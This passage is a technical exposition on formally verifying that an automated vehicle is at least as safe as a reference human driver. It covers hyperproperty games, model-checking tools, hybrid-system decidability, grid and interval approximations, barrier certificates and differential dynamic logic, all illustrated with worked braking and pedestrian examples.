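A model checker can avoid computing a complement by treating the lenient reading as a game. In *Verifying Hyperliveness*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) check formulas that mix the two quantifiers by using a strategy to resolve the existential one. As in the game for asynchronous requirements, a refuter builds the vehicle's run and a verifier builds the reference driver's, but here neither run can pause. In each round, the refuter chooses the vehicle's next state and the scenario inputs, then the verifier chooses the driver's next state. The verifier wins if the two finished runs satisfy the part of the formula after the quantifiers.

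As in that game, a winning strategy for the verifier proves the requirement. In the small braking example, a very simple winning strategy is to have the reference driver wait three steps before braking. The vehicle crashes only from gaps below 9 cells, and a driver who waits that long crashes from every gap below 12.

A position in the game consists of a vehicle state, a driver state, the state of an automaton that keeps track of the formula, and whose turn it is. Positions don't contain sets of states, so a program can solve the game in time polynomial in the size of the models. The running time grows faster with the size of the formula, because the problem is complete for doubly exponential time in that size.

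*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) points out another advantage. A winning strategy is often easier to check than to find, so it can serve as a certificate. A manufacturer could spend weeks searching for a strategy, or have engineers write one by hand, and submit it with the vehicle model. The authority would then only have to confirm that the strategy wins.

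However, the verifier may lose even though the claim is true. Suppose a road passes between two parked vans, and a pedestrian is about to walk out from behind one of them. At the first step, the reference driver has to look left or right. At the second step, the pedestrian appears. The reference driver collides only if they looked the wrong way, while the automated vehicle always collides.

| | Driver looks left | Driver looks right |
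|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes from the left | Avoids | Collides |
| Pedestrian comes from the right | Collides | Avoids |

The lenient reading holds. If the pedestrian comes from the left, the matching crash is one in which the driver looked right, and if the pedestrian comes from the right, it is one in which the driver looked left. The formula lets one pick the match after the pedestrian's side is known, but in the game the verifier has to choose where the driver looks before the refuter reveals the side. If the verifier chooses left, the refuter sends the pedestrian from the left, and the driver avoids the crash that the verifier needed. Choosing right fails in the same way. The verifier therefore has no winning strategy, and a checker that relies on the game can't reach a verdict.

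### Announcing the future

A *prophecy variable* gives the verifier the missing information. It is a new proposition p on the vehicle's trace, which the refuter may set to true or false at every step. The formula gets a condition that p tells the truth about what is to come:

∀ⱽπ ∃ᴿρ. G(p_π ↔ F left_π) → (F c_π → (same(π, ρ) ∧ F c_ρ)).

Here *left* means that the pedestrian is coming from the left, and *same* does not compare *p*. At the first step, *p* therefore predicts whether the pedestrian will come from the left. The verifier makes the driver look right if *p* is true and look left if *p* is false. If the prediction is correct, the driver crashes. If it is wrong, the part before the first arrow is false, so the whole formula is true and the verifier wins anyway.

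Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that adding prophecies in this way never changes whether the claim is true. Every trace of the original vehicle model has exactly one version with correct announcements, so the new formula still tests all of them, and the versions with false announcements pass automatically. They also note that, for ∀∃ formulas, some finite set of prophecies always lets the verifier win if the claim is true. But when AutoHyper appeared in 2023, programs could find the right prophecies automatically only for very small systems and a restricted class of formulas.

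The proof is valid even though it has the driver look the wrong way *because* the pedestrian will come from the other side. The driver model hasn't changed, and nobody in it can see the future. It always contained a run in which the driver looks right and a run in which the driver looks left. Only the person assembling the proof knows which side the pedestrian will come from, and uses this to pick a run, much as an investigator can say after a crash that a careful driver might have been looking the other way. The lenient reading requires only that a careful driver might have done so.

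It proves little about the vehicle, though. The vehicle hits every pedestrian, while a driver who looks each way half the time hits half of them. Each crash is excused because a driver looking the other way would also have crashed, but no single driver would excuse them all, since someone who always looks left never hits a pedestrian coming from the left.

A win for the verifier *without* prophecies is a stronger result. It means that the reference driver model permits a single way of driving that depends only on what has happened so far and crashes wherever the vehicle crashes. A regulator who finds the lenient reading too generous could require this, and the vehicle between the vans would then fail. The change would only stop hindsight from excusing a crash, and in the braking example the slowest driver would still set the standard. The verdict would also depend on modelling details that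 don't matter under the lenient reading, such as whether the pedestrian becomes visible just before or just after the driver commits to a side. Unless the model hides the vehicle's internal state, the verifier may also respond to it, although no real driver could see it.

Under the strict reading, hindsight instead counts against the vehicle, as in the case where the pedestrian stepped aside just after the vehicle had committed to a swerve.

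### Hiding information instead

The 2025 work on partial information can settle such cases without a prophecy. It starts from the negated claim: the vehicle crashes in some run, and every driver run in the same scenario avoids the collision. This has the form ∃π ∀ρ. The player who wants to prove it now chooses the vehicle's run and the pedestrian's side, and the opponent chooses where the driver looks.

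If the first player could watch the driver, they would wait to see which way the driver looks and send the pedestrian from that side. The driver would always avoid the collision, and the player would seem to have proved a false claim. In Beutner and Finkbeiner's game, each player therefore sees only their own run and those that come earlier in the formula. The first player sees nothing of the driver and has to choose a side in advance. Whichever side they choose, the opponent can make the driver look the other way and crash, so the first player loses.

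Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that a loss is conclusive for ∃∀ formulas. The negated claim is therefore false, and the lenient reading holds. Checking the negation this way gives the right answer for any formula with at most one change of quantifier. Their method also covers formulas with more changes, but for these a loss may again be inconclusive.

A player who can't see the driver must prepare for every state the driver might be in, so programs that solve such games usually track sets of states, which brings back the exponential growth. Games with several players who each see different things are undecidable in general, but the games here are decidable because the players form a hierarchy in which each one sees at least as much as those before it. Beutner and Finkbeiner expect the method to be most useful for certificates and for proofs that people construct interactively.

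### What the tools can do

MCHyper, the tool that scales furthest on the strict reading, can't find the matching runs that the lenient reading requires. According to *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), the user has to supply them as explicit witnesses for the existential quantifier.

*Bounded model checking*, which Hsu and colleagues brought to HyperLTL, unrolls both models for a fixed number of steps and translates the question into a logical formula. For trace properties, a solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy the formula, and industrial solvers are extremely good at this. When the requirement has both ∀ and ∃, some of the formula's variables also have a ∀ in front, which makes the problem much harder. *HyperQB* (Hsu, Rabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of this kind. If a system can run forever, the tool can't prove a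 requirement that has to hold at every step. If the system always stops within the bound, as a simulated cut-in does, the tool can show conclusively whether the requirement holds or fails.

AutoHyper, released in 2023, was the first tool complete for every HyperLTL formula. Beutner and Finkbeiner compared it with an early version of HyperQB, a bounded tool, on 13 existing problems. On the largest, a concurrent data structure with 4,941 states and a known bug, AutoHyper took 96 seconds and HyperQB took 618. On an algorithm for sharing access, with 996 states and a violation within ten steps, AutoHyper took 282 seconds and HyperQB took 17. HyperQB also gave the wrong answer on two of the 13 problems, so an authority has good reason to ask for certificates that it can check separately.

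They also used AutoHyper to measure how often the game fails to prove a true claim. In randomly generated problems with ∀ followed by ∃, the claim was true in 61.1% of cases and the game proved it in 60.4%, so it missed about one true claim in 90. The miss rate on random problems is weak evidence about traffic, where a driver often has to commit before a hazard is visible. The game was also slower than the complete method as the systems grew, although in theory it should scale better. The implementation they used may be the reason.

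*OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026), the most recent comparison, introduces a faster successor to AutoHyper and runs six tools on 120 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Almost all the formulas have at most one change of quantifier, like the comparative requirement. OmegaHyper solved all but seven problems, including 22 that neither of the two earlier tools of its kind could. It solved 37 that none of the bounded tools could, and 34 of these required a proof that no counterexample or witness exists. The bounded tools solved four that OmegaHyper couldn't, all with short witnesses in very large models. For a manufacturer, this suggests using a bounded tool to look for breaches during development and a complete one for the final proof.

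The number of joint states alone is a poor guide to whether OmegaHyper will succeed. It proved one claim about models with around 10¹⁴ joint states in 73 seconds, but failed on another problem with around 10¹². It does well when much of the variation comes from quantities that stay fixed during a run or that the model may choose afresh at every step, because it doesn't create separate states for these. In a driving model, the grip of the road and the driver's response time stay fixed, and the other car's next move may be a fresh choice. The gap and the speeds evolve from one step to the next, so the tool has to list their combinations one by one. The last stage of the check, however, also goes through the combinations of fixed quantities, and Pacheco found that this stops the tool on some of the largest problems.

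None of the 120 problems is about a road vehicle, but we can roughly estimate how many states such a problem would have. Suppose a model records the gap in steps of half a metre up to 50 m, the closing speed in steps of 0.5 metres per second up to 15, and the time since the cut-in began in tenths of a second up to 1.5 seconds. That is about 100 × 30 × 15 = 45,000 states, or up to 2 billion joint states for the vehicle and the driver. If the vehicle and the driver can each also be in any of 20 sideways positions, the count rises to 800 billion. Halving the steps for gap and speed multiplies either figure by 16. Half a metre is too coarse for the 26 m cut-in, where the vehicle fell short by only 25 centimetres.

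## What goes wrong when positions and speeds are continuous?

Gaps and speeds are real numbers, so a checker that lists states one by one has to round them first. The estimate of 2 billion joint states came from rounding the gap to half a metre. Rounding more finely takes more time and memory. Worse, under the lenient reading, rounding can make a vehicle that fails appear to pass.

### A braking controller as a hybrid system

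A *hybrid system* mixes continuous motion with discrete control decisions. The automated vehicle in the braking example is a small hybrid system with three continuous variables: the gap d, the closing speed w and a clock t that starts at the cut-in.

| Mode | How the variables change | What ends the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | d falls at rate w, w stays the same, t rises at rate 1 | t reaches 0.5 s, and the vehicle starts braking |
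| Braking | d falls at rate w, w falls at 6 m/s² | w reaches zero, and the vehicle is safe |
| Safe or crashed | Nothing changes | Nothing |

In either of the first two modes, the vehicle crashes if d falls below zero. The reference driver has the same modes but brakes at 7.5 m/s² and may leave the waiting mode at any moment between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds. Whether a system can ever enter a given state, such as "crashed", is a *reachability* problem.

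### No program can answer every case

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, looked for the point at which reachability becomes undecidable. It is decidable for timed automata, which are finite diagrams with clocks that all run at the same rate. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes it undecidable. So does adding one variable that runs at a different constant rate from the clocks, if the automaton may compare that variable with them. *Refining the Undecidability Frontier of Hybrid Automata* describes a similar boundary for systems that move at a constant velocity within each region of space. Reachability for these systems is decidable in two dimensions and undecidable in three.

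The proofs make a hybrid system simulate a simple computer with two counters. No program can decide for every such computer whether it eventually halts. A clock can store a counter's value n as the number 1/2ⁿ, so halving the number adds one to the counter. This works only if the clock has unlimited precision.

The comparative requirement is at least as hard to decide as reachability. Any hybrid system can serve as the vehicle, and we can pair it with a reference driver, not necessarily a realistic one, that has one run in each scenario and never collides. Because this driver never collides, it cannot excuse a collision by the vehicle, so the strict and lenient readings both require that the vehicle never collide. A program that could decide the comparative requirement for every pair of models could therefore decide reachability for every hybrid system, which is impossible.

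Simplifying the vehicle doesn't help. If there is only one scenario and the vehicle always crashes in it, the lenient reading holds exactly when the reference driver can reach a crash, and checking this is still a reachability problem.

### The decidable classes, and why cars fall outside them

The largest class for which Henzinger and colleagues give an algorithm is the *initialised rectangular automata*. In each mode, every variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval. Their example is a water tank whose level rises at 1 to 3 cm per second or falls at 2 to 4, depending on a valve. The automaton may never compare variables that change at different rates. Whenever a variable's rate changes, the variable must also get a new value that doesn't depend on the old one.

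The braking controller doesn't fit because its gap shrinks at the closing speed, which is itself a variable. The closing speed also goes from constant to falling when the brakes begin to act, so the automaton would have to discard the value of that speed just when it matters most.

A particular vehicle outside these classes may still be easy to check. The braking example needed only a few lines of algebra because its gap is a quadratic function of time. For polynomial models like this one, *quantifier elimination* can in principle settle either reading exactly, by turning a formula with ∀ and ∃ into an equivalent one without them. But the computing time of the standard algorithm grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, tried it on a small model of a steered vehicle. Mathematica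 timed out on position and heading together, though it handled each coordinate separately in at most 25 seconds. Also, most differential equations don't have polynomial solutions.

### How a grid excuses a bad vehicle

The usual remedy is to divide the continuous states into cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another whenever at least one state in the first can move into the second. The grid then *simulates* the real system. As *Efficient Loop Conditions for Bounded Model Checking Hyperproperties* (2023) defines it, this means that the states of the two can be paired so that the grid can match every move of the real system. Every real run therefore has a counterpart on the grid, which makes the grid safe to use for proving trace properties. For example, if no run on the grid crashes, no real run does.

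Checking the grid is unsafe for a requirement with an ∃, because the grid may contain runs that the real system doesn't have. Suppose the cells are 1 m wide, a step is 0.1 seconds and the reference driver is closing at 15 m per second. A gap of 40 to 41 m shrinks by 1.5 m in one step, to between 38.5 and 39.5 m. That range overlaps two cells, so the grid has an arrow to each. A run on the grid can take the lower cell every time, so that the gap shrinks by 2 m per step instead of 1.5 m.

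| | Real driver, slowest response | A driver on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the cut-in | 40 m | 40 to 41 m |
| Gap after 1.5 s | 17.5 m | 10 to 11 m |
| Distance needed to brake | 15 m | 15 m |
| Outcome | Avoids | Collides |

A vehicle with the same brakes as before but a response time of 1.45 seconds needs 40.5 m to stop from 15 metres per second, so it crashes if the gap is 40 m. The slowest real driver needs only 37.5 m, so the crash breaches the lenient reading. A model checker working on the grid nevertheless reports that the requirement holds, because it uses the colliding run in the last column as the witness. Even if the grid introduced no error during braking, the checker would accept every crash from a gap below 45 m.

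One could instead draw an arrow only when *every* state in a cell can move into the next cell, so that every run on the grid is real. In this example, neither arrow qualifies, because the next cell depends on where in the first cell the gap lies. The driver then has no runs on the grid, and every crash the vehicle has looks like a breach. Finer cells usually reduce both kinds of error but require many more states.

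In *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates*, Anand, Murali and colleagues (2021) argue for avoiding grids altogether because simulation relations may not preserve hyperproperties.

### Which way to round

The grid failed because it added runs to the wrong system. An *over-approximation* contains every real run and may add others, while an *under-approximation* contains only real runs but may miss some. Which one is safe depends on whether the requirement must hold for every run of the system or for at least one.

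| Reading | To prove it | To disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Over-approximate both systems | Under-approximate both systems |
| Lenient | Over-approximate the vehicle's runs, under-approximate the driver's colliding runs | Under-approximate the vehicle's runs, over-approximate the driver's colliding runs |

For the strict reading, if no breaching pair of runs exists even after one has added extra runs to both systems, none exists in reality. The extra runs can cause false alarms but can't hide a breach. For the lenient reading, write C⁺ for a set of crash scenarios that may be too large and C⁻ for one that may be too small. A proof then goes through the chain

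C(V) ⊆ C⁺(V) ⊆ C⁻(R) ⊆ C(R),

in which only the middle step needs checking. An under-approximation of the driver is often easy to find, because a single well-chosen run per scenario may be enough. In the braking example, the slowest driver is enough.

Some software verification tools already track both over- and under-approximations of a program's possible states. *Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* (2025) describes one, Hypra, which also lets the user supply hints for the existential witnesses.

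Goubault and Putot apply the same rule to continuous motion. Consider all numbers z such that for every a between −1 and 1 there is a b between −1 and 1 with z = a + 3b. Choosing b can move z by up to 3 in either direction, but up to 1 of that may be needed to cancel a, so z can be anything from −2 to 2. In a nonlinear system, the effects of a and b are known only within bounds. Suppose a's effect is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b's is between 2.9 and 3.1. Taking the largest effect for a (the ∀ variable) and the smallest for b (the ∃ variable) gives −1.8 to 1.8, which is certainly inside the true set. The opposite choice gives −2.2 to 2.2, which certainly contains the true set.

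For one coordinate of the steered vehicle, the method showed that the reachable set contains the interval from −0.095 to 0.590 and lies within the interval from −0.1 to 0.605. The method works for any number of alternations between ∀ and ∃, and it handled problems with thousands of variables in tens of seconds. However, the variables must be numbers, not functions of time. A driver's response time is one number, but if the driver can choose a new steering angle every tenth of a second, describing the steering during a three-second cut-in takes 30 numbers.

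*Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot, 2026) turned this into a search for all the situations in which a quantified condition holds. The program tests a box of situations. If the bounds prove that the condition holds throughout the box, or fails throughout, the program records the result. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half, continuing until the pieces are smaller than a chosen size.

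The strict reading of the braking example fits this form. At closing speed w, the fastest reference driver needs 0.2w − w²/60 metres more than the vehicle, and the requirement holds at every gap if this difference is never negative. For speeds between 8 and 10 metres per second, the difference is 0.45 metres at the midpoint and changes by at most 0.134 metres from there to either end. It therefore stays positive, and the requirement holds throughout the interval.

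In one test, the program had to find all points in a square that stay far enough from an object moving in a circle. It left 6.0% of the square undecided after 25 seconds. With pieces a tenth as wide, it left 0.4% undecided but took 3,100 seconds. In a test with a robot arm, it took 291 seconds to reduce the undecided share to 0.8%.

### The tie at 12 metres per second

In the braking example, cutting the interval around w = 12 into smaller pieces never settles whether the requirement holds there. At that speed, the vehicle needs 6 m to respond and 12 m to brake, and the fastest reference driver needs 8.4 m and 9.6 m, so both need exactly 18 m. A program that computes each distance only to within a millimetre, or even a micrometre, can't determine whether one is longer. Exact algebra shows that the strict reading just holds. But if the vehicle responded a thousandth of a second later, it would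 need 1.2 cm more than the driver, and the requirement would fail.

Numerical methods therefore need a margin, and *delta-decision procedures* include one. Given a sentence about real numbers and a tolerance δ, they return either that the sentence is false or that a slightly weakened version of it is true. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines the weakening as replacing every condition of the form "x > 0" with "x > −δ". It states that an algorithm can do this for every δ above zero and every sentence whose variables have bounded ranges, however ∀ and ∃ alternate.

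The safe sentence to ask about is "there is a breach". If the sentence were instead "the vehicle is at least as good as the driver at every speed", the answer that its weakened version is true would leave open that the vehicle is slightly worse. With a tolerance of 10 cm, the braking example gives the following results.

| Closing speeds | What is true | What the procedure can answer |
|---|---|---|
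| 5 to 11 m/s | The vehicle always needs at least 18 cm less than the driver | No breach |
| 5 to 12 m/s | No breach, but a tie at 12 m/s | Either answer |
| 5 to 13 m/s | Breach above 12 m/s | A breach, or within 10 cm of one |

So a vehicle that breaches the requirement never passes, one that exceeds it by at least the tolerance always passes, and one in between may pass or fail. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014) notes that even a false alarm is informative, because it shows that a small disturbance could change the result. I expect few engineers would defend a design that meets the requirement with no margin.

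If a regulator sets a margin by requiring the vehicle to need at least 10 cm less distance than the driver, the highest closing speed at which this vehicle passes drops from 12 to about 11.5 metres per second. The vehicle also fails below about 0.5 metres per second, where both distances are so short that they can't differ by 10 cm.

Under the lenient reading, "there is a breach" has the form ∃∀. According to Goubault and Putot, the solver dReal handles this form but no further quantifier alternations. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) extends the approach to a wide range of nonlinear hybrid systems, as long as the runs are bounded, as they are in a cut-in. This doesn't contradict the undecidability results, because a counter stored as 1/2ⁿ soon becomes smaller than any fixed tolerance, and the imitation computer then breaks down. More recent work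 drops the time limit for properties that survive small disturbances, and *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a complete proof system for such reachability properties.

### Certificates for pairs of runs

A *barrier certificate* avoids both the grid and the calculation of reachable sets. It is a function of the state that is at most zero at every permitted start, is positive in every bad state, and never increases during a run. If such a function exists, no run from a permitted start can reach a bad state.

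For the braking example, one can write such a function down. Let r be the time left before the brakes act and b the braking strength, and define the spare distance as

s = d − wr − w²/(2b).

The value of s stays constant while the follower waits, because d and wr both fall at rate w, and during braking, because d and w²/(2b) both fall at rate w. A follower crashes exactly when s is negative, so −s is a barrier certificate for all starts with enough room.

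Anand and colleagues define an *augmented* barrier certificate in the same way on the product of two systems, so the function B takes a pair of states. For the comparative requirement, the bad pairs are those in which the vehicle has crashed and the driver is safe. One candidate is B = s(driver) − s(vehicle), where s is the spare distance. In a bad pair, s is at least zero for the driver and negative for the vehicle, so B is positive. If both start with the same gap and closing speed, and the vehicle is compared with the fastest driver, B is w²/60 − 0.2w. This is at most zero up to 12 metres per second, the same limit found by algebra for the strict reading.

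For ∀∃, B only has to be non-increasing for a suitable choice of the driver's input. If x and u are the vehicle's state and input, y and v are the driver's, and f and g give their next states, the condition is

∀x ∀u ∀y ∃v. B(f(x, u), g(y, v)) ≤ B(x, y).

The driver's *state* y takes a ∀, even though the driver's run takes an ∃, because if a suitable input existed only in some states, the driver might have none at the next step. In the braking example, the input is whether to keep waiting, up to the deadline of 1.5 seconds. If r is the time left until the deadline, waiting leaves B unchanged. B now starts at w²/60 − w, so the certificate proves the lenient reading for speeds up to 60 metres per second.

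The driver's input depends only on the current states and the vehicle's current input, as in the game without prophecies, so this method also fails for the pedestrian between the parked vans. The certificate also only rules out bad pairs and doesn't guarantee that the driver's crash happens. That is enough in a cut-in, where every run soon ends. When runs can go on forever, matching programs step by step has a similar gap. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) closes that gap by adding a progress condition.

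For more complicated formulas, Anand and colleagues build an automaton that accepts the violations, then look for certificates that block every path to acceptance. For ∀∃ formulas, different paths can have different certificates, provided the automaton is deterministic and paths that fork at the same point share a certificate. Choosing which steps to block is partly trial and error.

The automatic search for a certificate assumes that the system and the sets are described by polynomials. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a polynomial written as a sum of squares, such as w² − 2w + 2 = (w − 1)² + 1, is clearly never negative. The engineer fixes the degree of B, and a solver searches for coefficients that turn each condition into a sum of squares. The solver replaces ∃v with an explicit polynomial rule for the second system's input.

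The first case study is a car carrying cash from a bank on a single-lane road. An observer who can measure the car's speed to within 0.15 shouldn't be able to tell whether it started at the bank. This is a ∀∃ requirement: for every run that starts at the bank, some second run that starts elsewhere must have nearly the same speed throughout. In about 35 seconds, the solver found a certificate of degree 2 and a rule for the car in the second run. The rule sets the second car's acceleration to 0.983 times the square of the first car's speed, minus the square of the second car's speed, plus the first car's acceleration.

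As printed, this witness rule can break the model's limits. If the cars travel at 0.6 and 0.5 and the first isn't accelerating, the second would have to accelerate at about 0.10, but the model allows at most 0.04. The requirement still seems to be true, because the second car can start at the same speed as the first and copy it. But in a lenient comparison, the same mistake would excuse a vehicle by comparing it with a driver who does something the driver model rules out. An authority should therefore check the witness rule as well as the certificate.

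The second case study shows that a heating controller keeps the room between 20 and 25 °C if the starting temperature is within half a degree of 21 °C, as it does from exactly 21 °C. This is a ∀∀ requirement, and the solver took about 19 seconds.

The first system has only two variables and the second only one. Each runs in discrete time and follows a single polynomial rule, so a controller that switches between waiting and braking would need extra conditions for the switch. If the search for a certificate fails, the requirement may still hold, and a certificate of higher degree might prove it. In *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since developed certificates for systems with random behaviour. These also need no grid, and they give a guarantee about the probability that the property holds.

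### HyperSTL and inexact matches

HyperLTL describes traces that advance in steps. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) describes real-valued signals in continuous time, with conditions such as d < 0 and time windows in seconds. HyperSTL adds quantifiers over traces, and *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) sets out its syntax and uses it for planning. The lenient reading for a five-second cut-in becomes

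∀ⱽπ ∃ᴿρ. F₍₀,₅₎ (d_π < 0) → (same(π, ρ) ∧ F₍₀,₅₎ (d_ρ < 0)),

where the subscript on F is the time window. A condition may also refer to two traces at once, for example to require that two speeds differ by at most 0.1.

Writing the requirement in HyperSTL is much easier than verifying it. *On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) reports that a model checker for HyperSTL is very difficult to build, and instead uses a related logic that existing tools for timed automata can check. Most uses of HyperSTL have involved testing. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) adds probabilities to HyperSTL and estimates them from samples.

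Continuous signals also make same(π, ρ) harder to satisfy, since two recordings of a car's path almost never agree exactly. Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020) faced this problem with diesel emission tests in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*. They wanted to know whether a car's emissions rise sharply when its speed differs only slightly from the official test cycle, which suggests that the software recognises the test. But a human driver can't follow the prescribed speeds exactly and may be a moment early or late. So they let two signals match if every value in either signal is close to a value the other takes at nearly the same time. With these tolerances, their analysis flagged a case of manipulated software that the earlier definition had missed.

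Adding a tolerance to same(π, ρ) gives every run more matches, which makes the strict reading stricter and the lenient reading more lenient. If gaps that differ by up to half a metre count as the same scenario, then for a car travelling at 15 metres per second, the largest gap from which the lenient reading permits a crash rises from 37.5 m to almost 38 m.

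## How far does deductive proof get?

A deductive proof avoids rounding because it never lists states. A step that is valid for a letter is valid for every number the letter can stand for. In the braking example, suppose the vehicle responds after a seconds and brakes at b m/s², while the slowest reference driver responds after r seconds and brakes at c m/s². At any closing speed w above zero, the vehicle meets the lenient reading at every gap exactly when

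w(1/(2b) − 1/(2c)) ≤ r − a.

With the example's numbers, this gives w ≤ 60, as before. A manufacturer who fits stronger brakes only has to substitute the new value of b. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) takes this approach for a feature that drives within one lane. It leaves the braking limits and the controller's sampling time as symbols, so one proof covers many specific vehicles.

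### Writing the requirement with programs

André Platzer developed the logic they use, *differential dynamic logic* (dL), for proofs about hybrid systems. In dL, the model of a car is a short program that mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | Sets x to any real number |
| ?P | Continues if P is true and otherwise discards the run |
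| {x′ = f & Q} | Lets x change at rate f, for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α* | Runs α any number of times, including none |

The automated vehicle in the braking example becomes the program A:

t := 0; {d′ = −w, t′ = 1}; ?(t = 0.5); {d′ = −w, w′ = −6}; ?(w = 0).

The gap d shrinks at the closing speed w until the clock t reads 0.5. The brakes then reduce w by 6 m/s every second until it reaches zero. A differential equation may stop at any moment, so the two tests discard the runs in which it stops too early or too late. The gap can fall below zero, and a negative gap at the end means a collision. The reference driver's program R uses its own copies of the three variables, a braking rate of 7.5 m/s² and ?(0.7 ≤ t ≤ 1.5) as its first test.

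The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. Write coll_A for "the vehicle's final gap is negative", and coll_R likewise for the driver. If both start with the same gap and closing speed, the lenient reading is

[A](coll_A → ⟨R⟩ coll_R),

and the strict reading is [A][R](coll_A → coll_R). Although R runs after A, the driver still faces the original scenario, because A doesn't change any of R's variables.

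So dL can express the requirement without any extension. But in this form, the formula relates only the programs' start and end states. Anything else the two drives must share, such as when the other car starts to brake and how hard, has to be a variable that both programs read. A few such variables are enough for a simple cut-in, but they can't describe a path that may change in any way at every instant.

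### Proving "every run" and "some run"

A proof of an [A] formula has to establish what states the differential equations lead to. A *differential invariant* can do this without solving the equations. If an expression is at least zero at the start and its rate of change is never negative during the motion, it is still at least zero at the end. If the rate is always zero, the expression stays constant. The spare distance used for the barrier certificates is an invariant of this kind. While the vehicle brakes, the spare distance is d − w²/12, where d is the gap and w is the closing speed. It stays constant, so the gap at standstill equals the spare distance at the start of braking.

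A proof about a controller that makes repeated decisions also needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses one to prove a distance rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published safety model for self-driving cars. The invariant is that the rear car, braking at its weakest permitted rate, would stop no farther along the road than the front car braking at its hardest. Every decision the rule allows preserves the invariant, so the cars don't collide, however many decisions follow. Strauss and Mitsch carried out the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks dL proofs and partly automates them.

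A proof of ⟨R⟩ coll_R needs only one run, but it must specify which one. In the braking example, that run is the one in which the driver waits 1.5 seconds.

### Quantifier elimination

If the equations of motion have polynomial solutions, an algorithm can in principle do without a human to find the witness. Once the solutions have replaced the programs, the lenient reading at closing speed w is

∀d (0.5w + w²/12 > d → ∃r (0.7 ≤ r ≤ 1.5 ∧ rw + w²/15 > d)).

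Quantifier elimination can then remove the ∀ and the ∃. In school algebra, for example, "there is an x with ax² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4ac ≥ 0 if a isn't zero. In the braking example, some permitted r satisfies the inner condition exactly when r = 1.5 does, so removing ∃r leaves 1.5w + w²/15 > d. Removing ∀d then leaves 0.5w + w²/12 ≤ 1.5w + w²/15, or w ≤ 60.

*Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025) recounts the history of quantifier elimination over the real numbers. In the 1940s, Alfred Tarski showed that it is always possible for polynomial equations and inequalities, but no fixed tower of exponents bounds his algorithm's running time. In 1975, George Collins published an algorithm whose running time is doubly exponential. If that meant exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps for n variables, going from four variables to five would raise the number of steps from 65,536 to 4.3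 billion.

In theory, the comparative requirement should be one of the easier cases. According to *Pseudo-Complex Quantifier Elimination* (2026), the time is only singly exponential if the number of alternations between ∀ and ∃ is bounded, and here they alternate once. But the usual general-purpose method, a refinement of Collins's algorithm, takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables, whether or not they have a quantifier. Each quantity left as a letter to make the proof general therefore increases the running time.

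Quantifier elimination fails for many realistic motions. For example, if drag slows a car in proportion to its speed, its speed after t seconds is v₀e^(−t) and the distance it has covered is v₀(1 − e^(−t)). Some statements with exponentials have no equivalent without quantifiers. If Schanuel's conjecture in number theory holds, an algorithm could still decide whether such statements are true, but this result doesn't provide a practical method.

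### Two cars and a wall

Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues (2019), in *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to compare two motions without solving the equations for either. They worked with an industrial partner and wanted to prove statements such as "braking earlier makes the collision slower".

In the main example, two cars start from rest, one metre from a wall. The first accelerates towards it at 1 m/s² and the second at 2 m/s². The equations are easy to solve here and give impact speeds of about 1.41 and 2 metres per second.

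The second car has the greater acceleration at every moment, so by integration it has the greater speed at every moment. It also hits the wall at a higher speed, but this doesn't follow from that, because the cars reach the wall at different times. The second car arrives after 1 second and the first after 1.41 seconds, so the first car has an extra 0.41 seconds to accelerate.

With other accelerations, the extra time can reverse the result. Suppose that after one second the accelerations jump to 10 and 20 m/s². By then the second car has hit the wall at 2 metres per second. The first is halfway there, travelling at 1 metre per second, and speeds up to 3.3 metres per second over the remaining half metre. The first car hits the wall faster even though its acceleration is lower at every moment.

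Kolčák and colleagues therefore compare the cars at the same place. Their method, *time stretching*, speeds up or slows down one motion's clock so that both cars pass each point together. In the original example, the second car's clock must run at about 71% of its normal speed. A time stretch is a function K that starts at zero and always increases. If a motion obeys x′ = f(x), the stretched motion obeys x′ = K′f(x).

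K itself may contain a logarithm, which dL can't express. But a proof needs only its rate K′, and for two cars this is just the ratio of their speeds, v₁/v₂. The *synchronisation rule* uses this ratio to combine the two motions into one:

x₁′ = v₁, v₁′ = a₁, x₂′ = v₂(v₁/v₂), v₂′ = a₂(v₁/v₂).

Differential invariants apply to this combined motion because it is a single system of equations. To use the rule, one picks a quantity from each system, such as its position, and shows that the two quantities start equal, both strictly increase, and are equal whenever the comparison takes place. A car at rest violates the second condition, so the rule doesn't apply to the wall example as first stated. The first case study gives the cars a positive starting speed.

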